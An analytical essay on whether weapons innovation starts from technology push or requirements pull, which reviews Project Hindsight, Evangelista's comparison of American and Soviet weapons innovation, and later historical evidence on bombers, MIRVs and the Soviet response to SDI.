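# Technology push and requirements pull in weapons innovation and military AI

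## What technology push and requirements pull mean, and how to tell them apart

Technology push and requirements pull are two accounts of how a new weapon begins. Under technology push, people start with a technical possibility and then look for a military use and a sponsor. Under requirements pull, which economists call demand pull, a military need comes first and technologists then try to meet it. Scholars of strategic studies have long disputed which account fits better, and the answer matters to a government that wants fewer weapons. If weapons start in laboratories, the government has to restrain research, but if they start with military needs, cutting research will achieve less than changing what the armed forces believe they need. Matthew Evangelista addressed the question by comparing American and Soviet weapons in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988). It has come back with military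 AI because companies now build the strongest models for civilian customers.

The terms "push" and "pull" came out of research on civilian industry. *Pushes and Pulls*, a history of the demand-pull model, dates them to the 1960s, when scholars from several disciplines began to study innovation from the demand side instead of the supply side. Civilian demand comes from many buyers, but the government is the only direct customer for military research and decides what to buy and how many, as the Office of Technology Assessment told the US Congress in *Evaluating Defense Department Research* (1990). Military pull is therefore fairly concrete, in that someone in the armed forces or a ministry states a need.

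### From idea to deployed weapon

In *Death Dust*, a history of radiological weapons (which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion), Potter, Bidgood and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Invention is the creation of a new idea. Innovation turns that idea into a tangible product and ends when an organisation adopts it. Diffusion is the spread of the idea or product to another organisation, which may or may not adopt it. The idea of radiological weapons apparently spread from the United States to the Soviet Union, but neither country mass-produced or deployed them. Technology push and requirements pull are rival claims about how an invention becomes an innovation.

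Most of this literature concerns the American system, where weapons development runs roughly as follows. Someone has an idea and tests whether it can work. General technology budgets pay for this work. In the 1960s the Pentagon numbered these budgets 6.1 (research), 6.2 (exploratory development) and 6.3 (advanced development). An armed service then issues a formal requirement, an official document stating what capability it needs. The requirement normally allows engineering development (6.4) to begin, in which a contractor designs the actual weapon. Testing and procurement follow, and then units receive the weapon and train with it.

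Real programmes are messier than these two terms suggest. Engineers who set out to build something new often find that a part does not work as expected and go back to research. Leaders also cannot simply order what they want. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with the moon landing. Reaching the moon by the end of the decade was a plausible goal in 1960, but it would have been overambitious in 1950 and "hare-brained" in 1940. The Office described research priorities as the result of repeated bargaining among users who want hardware, scientists who know what is possible and policy makers who define what counts as a benefit. Researchers soon learn which proposals meet the official criteria and shape their own to fit.

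That last habit matters a great deal to anyone tracing where a weapon came from. A project needs a formal requirement to go ahead, so people who want it approved learn to justify it in those terms. Manufacturers have similar reasons to influence what the services ask for. In *The European defense market*, Bellais and Fiott (2017) describe a "follow-on principle", by which governments keep arms firms in business with a steady run of successor contracts. France launched development of the Rafale fighter when its predecessor, the Mirage 2000, entered production in the late 1970s, partly to preserve industrial capabilities. The firms in turn promote replacements built on technology they already master. Customers can evidently push technology too. Bellais and Fiott cite reports by public auditors in France, Britain and the United States that show governments or their militaries often choosing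 immature technology that most military requirements do not need.

### Three questions for classifying a case

Since the requirement itself is weak evidence, a historian has to look at what happened before it. Three questions do most of the work:

- Who had the idea first, a technologist or someone speaking for the military user?
- Who paid for the work before a formal requirement existed?
- Did advocates cite a foreign threat before the weapon had sponsors, or only afterwards?

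Technology push is more likely if the idea came from a technologist, a laboratory funded the work from its own budget, and people cited a threat only late in the argument. Requirements pull is more likely if a user complained about a problem, serious work began only after the service asked for it, and the threat was part of the argument from the start.

Procurement paperwork alone is not enough to tell technology push from requirements pull. Suppose a navy issues a requirement in March for a towed underwater sensor that weighs less than 400 kilograms and can hear a quiet submarine at 20 kilometres. It signs a contract in September, and ships receive the sensor three years later. In the requirements-pull version, the fleet had lost track of submarines in two successive exercises, an admiral demanded a remedy, and staff officers worked out the range and weight from the ships they had. In the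 technology-push version, an engineer had built the sensor two years earlier with leftover research money. It weighed 380 kilograms and reached 21 kilometres. The engineer showed it to a friendly captain, whose staff drafted a requirement around it and added a paragraph on enemy submarines. The requirement, the contract and the delivery records could be identical in both versions. To tell them apart, a researcher would need earlier evidence, such as laboratory notebooks, small budget lines and drafts of the requirement. The final requirement still offers one clue if its figures are ones that a prototype already met.

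The three answers will not always agree, and the starting point is debatable. The engineer in the second version may have worked in a laboratory that the navy founded to hunt submarines, in which case a need came first. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, reviewed the civilian debate and concluded that the answer depends on how the researcher bounds the question. For weapons, it is sensible to count only needs specific enough to favour one kind of device over others. A request for a towed sensor meets that test, but a standing wish to find submarines is too general.

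### What push and pull do not imply

Technology push differs from technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by a logic of its own and society has to adapt, because push requires people such as an inventor, a patron and an officer willing to listen. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, attacked determinism in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. He argued that missiles grew more accurate for decades not by a natural trajectory but because particular institutions, among them Charles Stark Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT, kept working on accuracy and found sponsors who kept paying. Civil aviation used the same family of instruments, but the drive for accuracy levelled off there because airlines cared more about reliability and cost. On this view, even a clear case of push requires an explanation of who kept the work going. Sickler (2021), in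 *The Technology Triad*, makes a related complaint that research on military innovation either plays technology down or separates it from the social process around it.

Pull is easy to confuse with action-reaction, the view that each state arms mainly in response to what its rival builds or may build. The political scientist Stephen Rosen, whom Potter and colleagues quote, wrote that innovations in one nation "will trigger matching or responsive innovations in another", with military technical intelligence as the link. But a rival's weapon can set off either pull or push. It is pull when a general staff reads an intelligence report and asks for a way to counter the weapon, and push when a laboratory uses the same report to argue for a design it had not yet sold. Pull can also occur without a new foreign weapon, as when an army wants a lighter howitzer that helicopters can lift. The timing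 of a threat is therefore more useful than its presence for telling push from pull.

### The case for push

Some of the people who argued most forcefully that technology push drives weapons innovation had run military science themselves. Solly Zuckerman was chief scientific adviser to the British Ministry of Defence in the early 1960s. In *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982), Zuckerman wrote that the technician in the laboratory, not the commander in the field, starts the process of formulating a military need. In this account, the military chiefs mostly pass on the laboratories' views. Herbert York directed the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory before becoming the Pentagon's first director of defense research and engineering. York's *Race to Oblivion* (1970) describes, from the buyer's perspective, how technologists sold their ideas after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite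 in 1957. They offered alarming accounts of Soviet progress and remedies to match.

Marek Thee, a peace researcher in Oslo, turned this into a general theory in *Military Technology, Military Strategy and the Arms Race* (1986). He argued that military technology supplies the "push power" of the arms race and sets off a second force, the pull of the political and economic interests that depend on armaments. He therefore proposed limiting the funding of military research and setting up national and international bodies to assess new military technology early.

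Zuckerman and York are valuable sources on who approached whom. Their evidence is strongest for nuclear warheads and for the years around Sputnik, when few officers could judge a design and funding was easy to get. Both wrote as critics of the arms race, and neither tried to sample weapons systematically.

### Counting origins: Project Hindsight and TRACES

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which York had once headed, made the main attempt at a count in Project Hindsight. The Pentagon wanted to know what its research money had bought. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported the results in *Science* in 1967, and the office's *Project Hindsight* (1969) gives the full account.

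Teams of engineers and scientists studied 20 weapons and pieces of major equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Where they could, they chose systems with a comparable predecessor. They identified science and technology that the older system had lacked, then traced each item back to "events", meaning the conception of a new idea together with the first demonstration that it could work. They spent about three months on each system and documented 710 events in all. They estimated that a more exhaustive search might have found two to three times as many. They then sorted the events by the aim of the people who did the work.

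| Aim of the work | Share of events (%) |
|---|---|
| Science directed to a defence problem | 7 |
| Science directed to a non-defence problem | 2 |
| Undirected science | 0.2 |
| General-purpose technology for defence | 27 |
| Technology for a system concept or advanced development | 41 |
| Technology for a system already in engineering development | 20 |
| Technology not aimed at defence | 3 |

The four defence rows add up to 95 percent, the share that Sherwin and Isenson credited to a recognised defence need. The final report's narrower claim, that 61 percent of events had a specific system requirement as their objective, matches the rows for system concepts and engineering development. Undirected science accounted for 0.3 percent in the 1967 article and 0.2 percent in 1969, which is one or two of the 710 events.

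In 85 percent of events, the researchers were responding to a problem that someone outside their group had brought to them, which is good evidence of pull for components. Analysis of a foreign product was the main prompt in only 0.5 percent, but that is weak evidence about why the Pentagon wanted the whole system.

The figures are much weaker evidence about where weapons come from. The Hindsight teams started with systems that the Pentagon had already decided to build and examined who solved the problems along the way. For Minuteman II, about 60 percent of the events occurred after development had started. Such work serves a system requirement almost by definition, whoever first proposed the missile. The teams also studied only research that ended up in use, so their results could not include ideas that laboratories pushed and the services refused. Chait, Lyons and colleagues used the approach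 again in 2004–2006 to study the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. All four were successful weapons in service, so the same limit applies.

The tiny share for undirected science does not count against Zuckerman or York either, because they were complaining about weapons designers, whose work Hindsight would have placed in the defence rows. The same caution applies to Sarewitz (2016), who credits the great American technologies of the postwar decades to the "leashing of scientific creativity" to the Defense Department's technological needs. His argument is against leaving scientists to their curiosity, and it does not cover an engineer who is trying to sell the Pentagon a new warhead.

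Some of Hindsight's lesser findings are consistent with technology push. Half of the events cost less than $50,000 in the dollars of the time, which a laboratory could often find without a new programme. The final report also describes a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the recognised experts, in which the researcher commonly fell out with colleagues over the merit of an approach, moved away and found new funding.

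Supporters of basic science objected mainly that Hindsight counted almost nothing from before 1945. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) looked further back, at the origins of magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying molecules in frozen gas). All five originated in research with no practical mission, and such research made up about 70 percent of the key events. About 70 percent of those non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, so a window like Hindsight's would have missed most of them. However, none of the five was a weapon system, and five hand-picked successes are a small sample. Each agency also paid for a study that supported its own kind of spending.

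Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and rejected their conclusion that demand governs innovation, arguing that demand is necessary but not sufficient. Their objection most relevant to weapons is that the studies defined demand so broadly that it merged with need. Needs are practically unlimited, while demand means that a buyer will pay for a particular thing at a particular price. Every air force since 1940 has needed aircraft that radar cannot find, so that need does not explain why stealth aircraft first appeared in the 1970s. The military counterpart of demand is a funded requirement, and its date has to be compared with the date of the device. Hindsight's largest category, the 41 percent of events aimed at a system concept or advanced development, therefore cannot be classified as push or pull until someone finds out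 who proposed each concept.

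## Evangelista's comparison of American and Soviet weapons innovation

Evangelista set out to find who had first proposed tactical nuclear weapons, which armies intend for use against troops and airfields near the front instead of against cities. He concluded that the American weapons were innovation from below, started by scientists and military officials who later won over the leadership, whereas the Soviet weapons were innovation from above, ordered by leaders in response to the American ones. The comparison began as a doctoral thesis at Cornell University, *Technological innovation and the arms race* (1985). *Innovation and the Arms Race* extended it to the missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, popularly called "Star Wars".

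### The argument

Evangelista reasons from the character of a society to the behaviour of its laboratories:

1. Countries differ in domestic structure, meaning the relative strength and centralisation of state and society.
2. Domestic structure shapes how a country organises military research.
3. The organisation of research decides who is able to start something new.
4. The American state is weak and decentralised relative to society, while the Soviet state was strong and centralised, so the two countries innovate in opposite directions.

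Evangelista's comparison starts from the work of political economists such as Peter Katzenstein, who had used domestic structure to explain differences in foreign economic policy. In this work, a strong state is one whose officials can impose their aims on the rest of society. *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (Evangelista, 1989) gives the example of Poland and Romania in the 1970s. Both had communist governments, but the Polish party and state were crumbling while workers grew stronger, so only Romania could force austerity on its population after economic shocks.

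In weapons research, a weak state gives an inventor several places to seek support. An American engineer whom the Air Force turned away could try the Navy, a congressional committee or a newspaper, while a Soviet designer worked under one ministry and had few legitimate ways around it. Spare resources also matter, because a laboratory with uncommitted money can explore an idea before anyone asks for it. American laboratories had more of these resources, although Soviet institutes could also request funds for long-term work in areas such as propulsion and new materials.

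### Why Soviet designers avoided novelty

The best supporting evidence for the Soviet half of the argument comes from *The Process of Soviet Weapons Design* (1978) by Arthur Alexander of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US military. Alexander traced the caution of Soviet designers largely to central planning. Planners allocated supplies far in advance, and demand usually exceeded supply. Even with money in the budget, a designer could not simply buy a part that the plan had left out, and a new supplier might fail to deliver, so it was safer to use components already in production.

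Alexander had drawn this pattern from older weapons and got a chance to test it in 1976, when a Soviet pilot landed a MiG-25 interceptor in Japan. Western analysts found vacuum tubes in most of the electronics, rough welding, and an ejection seat and cockpit instruments from earlier aircraft. The MiG-25 was nevertheless very good at the one task it was designed for, intercepting fast targets at high altitude.

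Secrecy and compartmentalisation made innovation even harder. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982), a later report for the National Academy of Sciences, described research institutes, design bureaus and factories as separate organisations with their own procedures and incentives. Russians often remarked that ministries found it harder to deal with each other than hostile countries did. A civilian scientist might solve part of a military problem and send the answer to a numbered postbox without learning which weapon it was for, and so could hardly propose a better one.

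The same system worked well once the leadership had made a choice. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated defence production, could issue decisions legally binding on every organisation involved, and military work had first claim on materials and staff. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, describes concentrating scarce resources on a handful of priority projects as the traditional Soviet strategy. Simple designs with shared parts also suited long production runs and conscript soldiers. The T-62 tank had a manual transmission and a 40-year-old engine design, and Alexander estimated that it cost perhaps a third to a half less than its American counterpart, the M60A1.

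Alexander's work also poses a problem for Evangelista. Fundamentally new Soviet weapons did need a push from the top, but in the two cases Alexander examined, the idea came from scientists. After a Soviet physicist's important discovery about fission drew no American response in 1940, Soviet physicists concluded that the United States must have a large secret project. In late 1941 a small group of them urged the State Defence Committee to build a uranium bomb. The work stayed small until the Americans exploded their own bomb, and then Stalin demanded a massive acceleration. Long-range rockets followed a similar course. Specialists alerted the government to German work, and Stalin gave the decisive backing in 1946 and 1947.

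So Soviet scientists could propose ideas to their leaders, but they could not gather resources without them. The Soviet bomb fits Evangelista's description of a weapon that leaders mobilised the country to build, but its origin looks more like technology push than requirements pull. The contrast between the two countries was probably also narrowing by the time he published. Alexander reported that since the 1960s civilian research for the Soviet military had grown severalfold, and that institute directors had begun to act as "science entrepreneurs" who promoted ideas to decision makers. Some researchers wrote proposals around key phrases in Party programmes, much as American researchers fitted theirs to official criteria.

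### The two sequences

Evangelista divided each country's process into five stages, whose names Potter and colleagues adopt as a starting point for their own comparison.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technocratic initiative: scientists, often in touch with military officials, see a possible weapon and start work on it | Stifled initiative: people may see the same possibility, but secrecy, hierarchy and fixed plans keep them from pursuing it |
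| 2 | Consensus building: advocates recruit allies in laboratories, agencies and the armed services | Preparatory measures: specialists follow foreign work and do background research at low priority |
| 3 | Promotion: advocates take the case to senior officials, Congress and the public | High-level response: leaders decide to answer a foreign weapon |
| 4 | Open window: an outside event lets advocates present the weapon as the answer to a threat | Mobilization: leaders redirect people, money and materials to the project |
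| 5 | High-level endorsement: the top leadership adopts the weapon as national policy | Mass production: factories turn out the weapon in large numbers |

Most of the American effort goes into persuasion before the decision, while most of the Soviet effort goes into carrying it out. In the American sequence, advocates cite the foreign threat late, at the "open window" stage, to justify a weapon that they already want and that already has supporters in the bureaucracy. In the Soviet sequence, the foreign weapon is already a factor by the second stage and is the reason for the third.

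Neither sequence includes a separate stage for the formal requirement. If Evangelista is right, an American requirement should appear only after an armed service has joined the coalition, between consensus building and endorsement. A Soviet requirement should follow the leaders' decision, because until then the ministries have nothing to specify.

### American tactical nuclear weapons, 1947–1953

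The atomic bombs of 1945 weighed more than four tonnes, and only a heavy bomber could carry them. Scientists soon began to argue for smaller weapons that could support troops. They could make their case through the Panel on Long-Range Objectives, which met under the Defense Department's Research and Development Board. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the panel.

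The Army does not seem to have asked for such weapons in the early years. Evangelista cites "Trends in Warfare," a course that the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth taught in 1947–48. It covered the implications of atomic weapons, but the syllabus gives no sign that it included nuclear support for ground forces. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because atomic information was highly secret and officers with access to it could have discussed battlefield uses without putting them in a syllabus.

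Army officers had a reason to join the scientists, since the Air Force had the bombers and therefore the main role in atomic war. In November 1950 Major General James Gavin argued for tactical uses of the bomb in an article for fellow soldiers. Oppenheimer wrote for a wider public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1951. By that autumn Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was campaigning for a larger atomic arsenal, and Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was testifying to the Senate about money. Gavin's part shows that innovation from below is a broader idea than technology push, because a general who wants atomic weapons for the infantry is speaking for the user, even though he is well below the level at which governments make policy.

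In Evangelista's account, the Korean War was the open window, an idea he took from the political scientist John Kingdon. A window is a moment when advocates can attach a solution they already have to a problem that has just drawn attention. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Four weeks later Tracy Voorhees, a former under secretary of the Army, published "To Prevent a 'Korea' in Western Europe" in the *New York Times Magazine*. Project Vista, a study at the California Institute of Technology, then worked out what a defence of Western Europe would involve, and Oppenheimer helped to write its chapter on atomic weapons. A memorandum on expanding the atomic energy programme went to President Truman in January 1952, and the Vista report appeared the following month.

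The formal requirement came late, as Evangelista's scheme predicts. The Army's chief of staff sent the Joint Chiefs a paper on "Military Requirements for Atomic Weapons" on 26 May 1952, eighteen months after Gavin's article. That spring the United States secretly deployed some of the new systems in Britain and with naval forces in the Mediterranean. Because the paper was general, it may not have been the first requirement for every weapon it covered, so its date is better evidence of when the Army's leadership had committed itself than of when work on any particular bomb or gun began. High-level endorsement followed on 30 October 1953, when the Eisenhower administration approved a national policy that treated nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions.

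These dates support Evangelista on the origin of the weapons, but they fit the order of his stages less well. The window opened in June 1950, before Gavin and Oppenheimer had published, so much of the promotion took place during the war. Korea also seems to have done more than justify the weapons. The threat did not start the American programme, but it probably determined its size. The large increases in money and production came after the invasion, and without it the scientists might have ended up with a few prototypes.

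### The Soviet response

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and had few bombs to spare for battlefield use. In Evangelista's account, Soviet scientists and officers, unlike their American counterparts, did not campaign for tactical nuclear weapons. Stalin's system discouraged initiative on such matters, and work before the high-level decision was only preparatory.

The stimulus came from American deployments in Europe. Those of spring 1952 were secret and drew no public attention until 1953, when the United States also sent atomic artillery to West Germany. In September 1954 the Soviet army exploded an atomic bomb during a large exercise at Totskoye, near the southern Urals, while troops manoeuvred nearby. Mobilization and mass production lasted into the 1960s. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet that nuclear missiles would allow large cuts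 in troops, and during the 1960s Soviet divisions received large numbers of short-range nuclear missiles.

The foreign threat therefore appears early, and the order from above comes before the main effort. However, Stalin died in March 1953, in the middle of the period that matters most. His successors allowed officers to discuss nuclear war far more freely, and that change alone could have produced a burst of activity in 1953 and 1954. The timing fits a change of leader about as well as it fits a response to American weapons.

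The two halves of the comparison also rest on different kinds of evidence. For the United States, Evangelista used declassified memoranda, including records of the Joint Chiefs, and the transcript of Oppenheimer's security hearing. For the Soviet Union, he relied on published memoirs, biographies of scientists, military journals and Khrushchev's tape-recorded reminiscences. Records of a Soviet laboratory's rejected proposal would probably have existed only in a closed archive. His evidence is weakest for the "stifled initiative" stage because he had no good way to distinguish initiative that officials had stifled from initiative that had succeeded quietly.

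### From the neutron bomb to SDI

Evangelista thought later weapons followed the same pattern. *Technological innovation and the arms race* mentions advanced conventional weapons and the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. The neutron bomb fits his account of American innovation, since the concept is usually credited to one physicist, Samuel Cohen, who developed it in 1958.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is harder to fit to Evangelista's argument, because it appears to have been ordered from the top. Reagan announced it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and many senior officials learned of it only days beforehand. Evangelista argues that pressure for missile defence had been building "from the bottom" for years, chiefly from physicists and weapons designers at government laboratories such as Livermore. In March 1982, an investment firm was already advising clients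 that missile defence was a major national priority. The firm said funding had risen 57 percent over the previous year and would double in the next.

This is good evidence that Reagan did not invent the programme, but weaker evidence that it went through all five stages. SDI seems to have started from below, and rising budgets show that missile defence had supporters in the government. But the surprise among senior officials suggests that the laboratories skipped a stage by reaching the president before they had built much of a consensus.

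### Country or policy area

Evangelista also used these cases to address a debate among scholars of foreign policy over whether the way governments make decisions depends more on the policy area or on the country. If the policy area mattered more, military decisions would follow a similar process in different countries. Evangelista compared the two superpowers within this one policy area and found that their processes differed substantially. He concluded that domestic structure explains military policy as well as it explains foreign economic policy.

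Evangelista's result counts against the view that policy area alone determines how a state innovates, but it cannot show that policy area is unimportant, because he did not compare different areas. Other scholars had argued that the American state is stronger in some fields than in others. Evangelista answered that it could still count as weak in a comparison with the Soviet Union. That is fair, but the moon landing supports the objection. President Kennedy set that goal from above in 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit. The United States thus behaved, at least once in civilian space policy, much as Evangelista says the Soviet Union did.

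### Trading restraint for numbers

If American laboratories produce new kinds of weapons and Soviet factories respond with large quantities, each country is doing something that the other would make concessions to stop. *Technological innovation and the arms race* therefore proposes a trade in which the United States would restrain its technology and the Soviet Union would give up its numerical advantages. In *How technology fuels the arms race*, a July 1988 article for *Technology Review*, Evangelista added that attitudes would also have to change, notably the American belief that technological innovation is the surest guarantee of security.

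The trade is attractive because American restraint would also remove the reason for the next Soviet build-up. But Evangelista's theory implies that the United States would find its side much harder to carry out. A Soviet leader could order the army to scrap tanks, and inspectors could count those left, whereas an American president would have to restrain laboratories, the armed services, contractors and their supporters in Congress. The best time to do so would be during the first stage, when a project is small and has few defenders, but at that point the president has probably not heard of it.

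## Whether the contrast survives rival explanations and later evidence

Evangelista's comparison contains three claims: American weapons start with technologists, the Soviet system stifled initiative from below, and domestic structure causes the difference. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right. Soviet records were still closed when he published in 1988, so later historians have been able to check the Soviet half of the comparison in ways he could not.

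### American bombers and the MIRV

Evidence on bombers weakens the claim about American technologists. In *Flying Blind*, Brown (1992) used newly declassified records to study all fifteen postwar American strategic bomber programmes, from the B-35 to the B-2. Brown concluded that many of their major innovations came from Air Force reactions to strategic developments, not from technological opportunism or industry initiative. Brown also blames much of the programmes' cost and schedule trouble on the Air Force's tendency to demand performance far beyond the state of the art and to rush development.

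An overambitious requirement is fairly good evidence of pull, because its figures could not have come from an existing prototype. It is not conclusive evidence, because a firm competing for a contract may promise more than it can build, and a staff officer may copy that promise into the requirement.

In Evangelista's defence, bombers were familiar weapons by 1945. The Air Force had a settled mission and knew to ask for more range, speed and altitude. The Army of 1947 had no comparable experience with atomic weapons. Push may therefore be more common for new kinds of weapon and pull for better versions of old ones. Push probably contributed a good deal even to one of the bombers, the B-2, since Lockheed flew a small stealth demonstrator for the Pentagon's research agency in 1977, before the Air Force had a stealth bomber programme.

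The B-52 is harder to classify. Mandeles, who studied how it came to have jet engines, found no coherent search that led to that choice. Funding decisions and reviews of the requirements brought together different mixtures of people, problems and solutions at different times. The Air Force asked for a long-range bomber in 1946, and Boeing offered one with propellers. In October 1948, after an Air Force officer urged them to try jet engines, Boeing engineers redrew the aircraft as a swept-wing jet over a weekend in a hotel in Dayton, Ohio. The need for a long-range bomber came first, but the most novel feature of the design came from a conversation between the Air Force and the engineers.

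Brown's findings weaken the case for innovation from below less than the case for technology push. Air Force officers who want a faster bomber still fit Evangelista's American pattern, as General Gavin does in the Army. But "below" then covers almost everyone in the American system except the president and a few senior officials, which makes the claim easy to satisfy.

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to hit several separate targets, raise a different problem because several groups were working towards the idea at about the same time. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) credits the concept to the weapons analyst Albert Latter. In the early 1960s, rocket engineers were also learning to release several satellites from one upper stage, which takes much the same equipment. The officers who planned nuclear strikes at the time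 had more targets than missiles. *Making the MIRV* (Greenwood, 1975) traces several factors behind the programme.

Officials have also given different reasons for wanting MIRVs. A declassified history, *MIRV* (1976), names two principal requirements, getting through Soviet missile defences and covering a growing number of targets. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told Congress in the late 1960s that target coverage had come first, although many people understood the programme as an answer to Soviet defences. An official history from 1976 cannot settle the matter, because by then the programme had the formal requirements that any approved programme must have. The technical option and the military uses seem to have existed together by late 1964, when the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for both the Air Force and the Navy, so asking who had the idea first explains little about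 this weapon.

### Soviet industry and the Strategic Defense Initiative

If the Soviet system stifled initiative from below, the Soviet response to SDI should have begun with an order from the leadership. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) examined that response using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The collection includes copies of official documents and notes from the time. He found that many of the projects in the response predated Reagan's speech of March 1983.

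| Project | Purpose | Beginning |
|---|---|---|
| S-550 | Short-range missile defence of important sites | Continued a project from the early 1960s |
| Skif | Space-based laser for attacking satellites | 1976 |
| Kaskad | Space-based interceptors for attacking satellites | 1976 |
| A-135 and A-235 | Missile defence of the Moscow region and of other major centres | First government approval in 1978 |
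| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket carried by a MiG-31 fighter | November 1984 |
| Kamin | Space mines | New in July 1985 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptor launched from a missile silo | New in July 1985 |
| Albatros | Intercontinental missile with a gliding warhead | February 1987 |

The leadership was slow to react. Kataev's notes on the Military-Industrial Commission's agenda for the third quarter of 1983 list about 20 meetings, none on a subject that Podvig could link to Reagan's initiative. The defence industry was more enthusiastic. In August 1984 the Ministry of General Machine Building, which was responsible for missiles and spacecraft, ordered a demonstration version of Skif, and the government approved the new plan that December. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI prompted the decision. The more likely reason is that Energiya, the heavy rocket meant to launch Skif,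 was nearly ready, though SDI probably made the lobbying easier.

By the summer of 1985 the industry had combined its proposals into two packages. The Ministry of Radio Industry was responsible for D-20, which covered ground-based missile defence. General Machine Building's design bureaus produced SK-1000, which covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved both on 15 July 1985, but only for research and development. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defence. SK-1000 also included virtually every Soviet launcher and satellite programme then under way, including the Mir space station and navigation satellites. Podvig thinks the industry probably added these to get more reliable access to resources.

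Kamin and Naryad-V, the new anti-satellite weapons in the table, were part of SK-1000. Naryad-V was similar in concept to IS, an anti-satellite weapon that the Soviet Union deployed in the early 1970s. A design bureau under the Ministry of Radio Industry had led work on IS, but the Ministry of General Machine Building had complete control of Naryad-V. A ministry that wants its own version of another ministry's weapon is behaving much like the US Army in 1950, which wanted a share of the Air Force's atomic mission.

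The Soviet Union's best-known scientific advisers were not the source of the technology push. Westwick describes how the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who were well placed to advise the leadership, argued that the threat from SDI was overstated. Velikhov chaired an official commission that thought even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. This advice clashed with the interests of the ministries and design bureaus. The Energia bureau had already designed armed space stations, including one for striking targets on the ground, and the Ministry of General Machine Building's analysis institute was a prime source of alarm about SDI's potential.

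Westwick gives this alarm more weight than Podvig does. Some Soviet officials feared that American lasers in orbit could strike Soviet territory almost without warning, and Gorbachev raised the point in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. This fear could coexist with institutional interest, and the designers of Soviet battle stations could easily imagine American ones. But fear of SDI, which was announced in 1983, cannot explain projects that began in 1976. In 1985 the industry used SDI to promote its projects, much as American weapons advocates use outside threats in the stage Evangelista calls the "open window".

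Kontakt fits his Soviet pattern better. On 13 November 1984, the United States tested an air-launched anti-satellite weapon, which was not part of SDI, for the second time. Two weeks later, the Soviet government approved its own version. Soviet industry won approval with the familiar argument that the Soviet Union needed systems like the American ones.

On 14 October 1986, two days after Reagan and Gorbachev ended their summit in Reykjavik, the Politburo gave the military and industry a clear order to propose ways to counter an American missile defence. They replied in July 1987 with two programmes of mostly cheap measures, such as shortening missiles' engine burn time, but some of the core projects dated from 1984 or earlier. Leaders could also stop projects. In February 1987 the state commission in charge of Skif cancelled its planned weapons experiments, which had become a diplomatic embarrassment,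 and work on the laser spacecraft ceased that September. Industry prevailed in other disputes. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to end an upgrade of IS, but the upgraded system entered service in April 1991.

Evangelista could answer that ministries and design bureaus were already near the top of the Soviet system, and that a junior engineer with a radical idea still had nowhere to take it. Kataev's papers cannot refute this, because they mostly cover proposals that reached senior officials. But the history of Soviet beam weapons makes it less convincing. In the 1970s Soviet laboratories ran Terra-3, an extensive programme on lasers for missile defence, which ended in 1978 because the lasers did not perform well enough to intercept warheads. Officials discussed other beam weapons in the same decade and rejected all of them. People were evidently proposing radical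 weapons, and Terra-3 ended for a sound technical reason. The part of Evangelista's argument that survives is Alexander's earlier, narrower point that Soviet designers could not get serious resources without a decision at the top.

### Domestic structure or position in the race

Even if the two countries did innovate differently, domestic structure may not be the reason. A technological lead could produce the same contrast between two countries with identical institutions. In the leading country, someone would have to think of the new weapon, show that it can work and persuade sceptical superiors. Leaders in the other country would learn from intelligence reports that the weapon exists, and could order a copy without needing to be persuaded. Innovation would therefore appear to come from below in the leading country and from above in the other.

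This is awkward for Evangelista, who found that the United States usually led and the Soviet Union typically reacted. If the United States nearly always led, comparing the two countries cannot separate the effect of their institutions from the effect of being ahead. Reviewers in *Foreign Affairs*, *Millennium* and the *American Political Science Review* praised Evangelista's book, at least in the excerpts booksellers quote, but their praise for the framework does not resolve this problem.

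Formal models of arms races give the objection some support. Koubi's *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998) models how a country's position in a race to develop a new weapon affects its research effort. The leader outspends the laggard, and both try harder when the laggard catches up. In a version Koubi published a year later, the laggard spends more, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the assumptions. In both versions, position alone is enough to make countries behave differently. However, the models concern how much a country spends on research, not who inside it has the idea, so they make the objection plausible but don't confirm it.

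Weapons on which the Soviet Union led would be better evidence. The first intercontinental missile is the obvious candidate, though a messy one. The Soviet R-7 flew successfully in August 1957, four months before the American Atlas. Soviet leaders had ordered it in 1954 with no American missile to copy. They had a strong reason of their own, since American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe and Asia, while Soviet bombers had no such bases near the United States. This favours domestic structure, because the Soviet Union innovated from above even when it led. But Sergei Korolev's design bureau had been studying long-range missiles for several years before the order, and President Eisenhower made Atlas a top national priority in 1955, before the R-7 had flown, so neither country was simply following the other.

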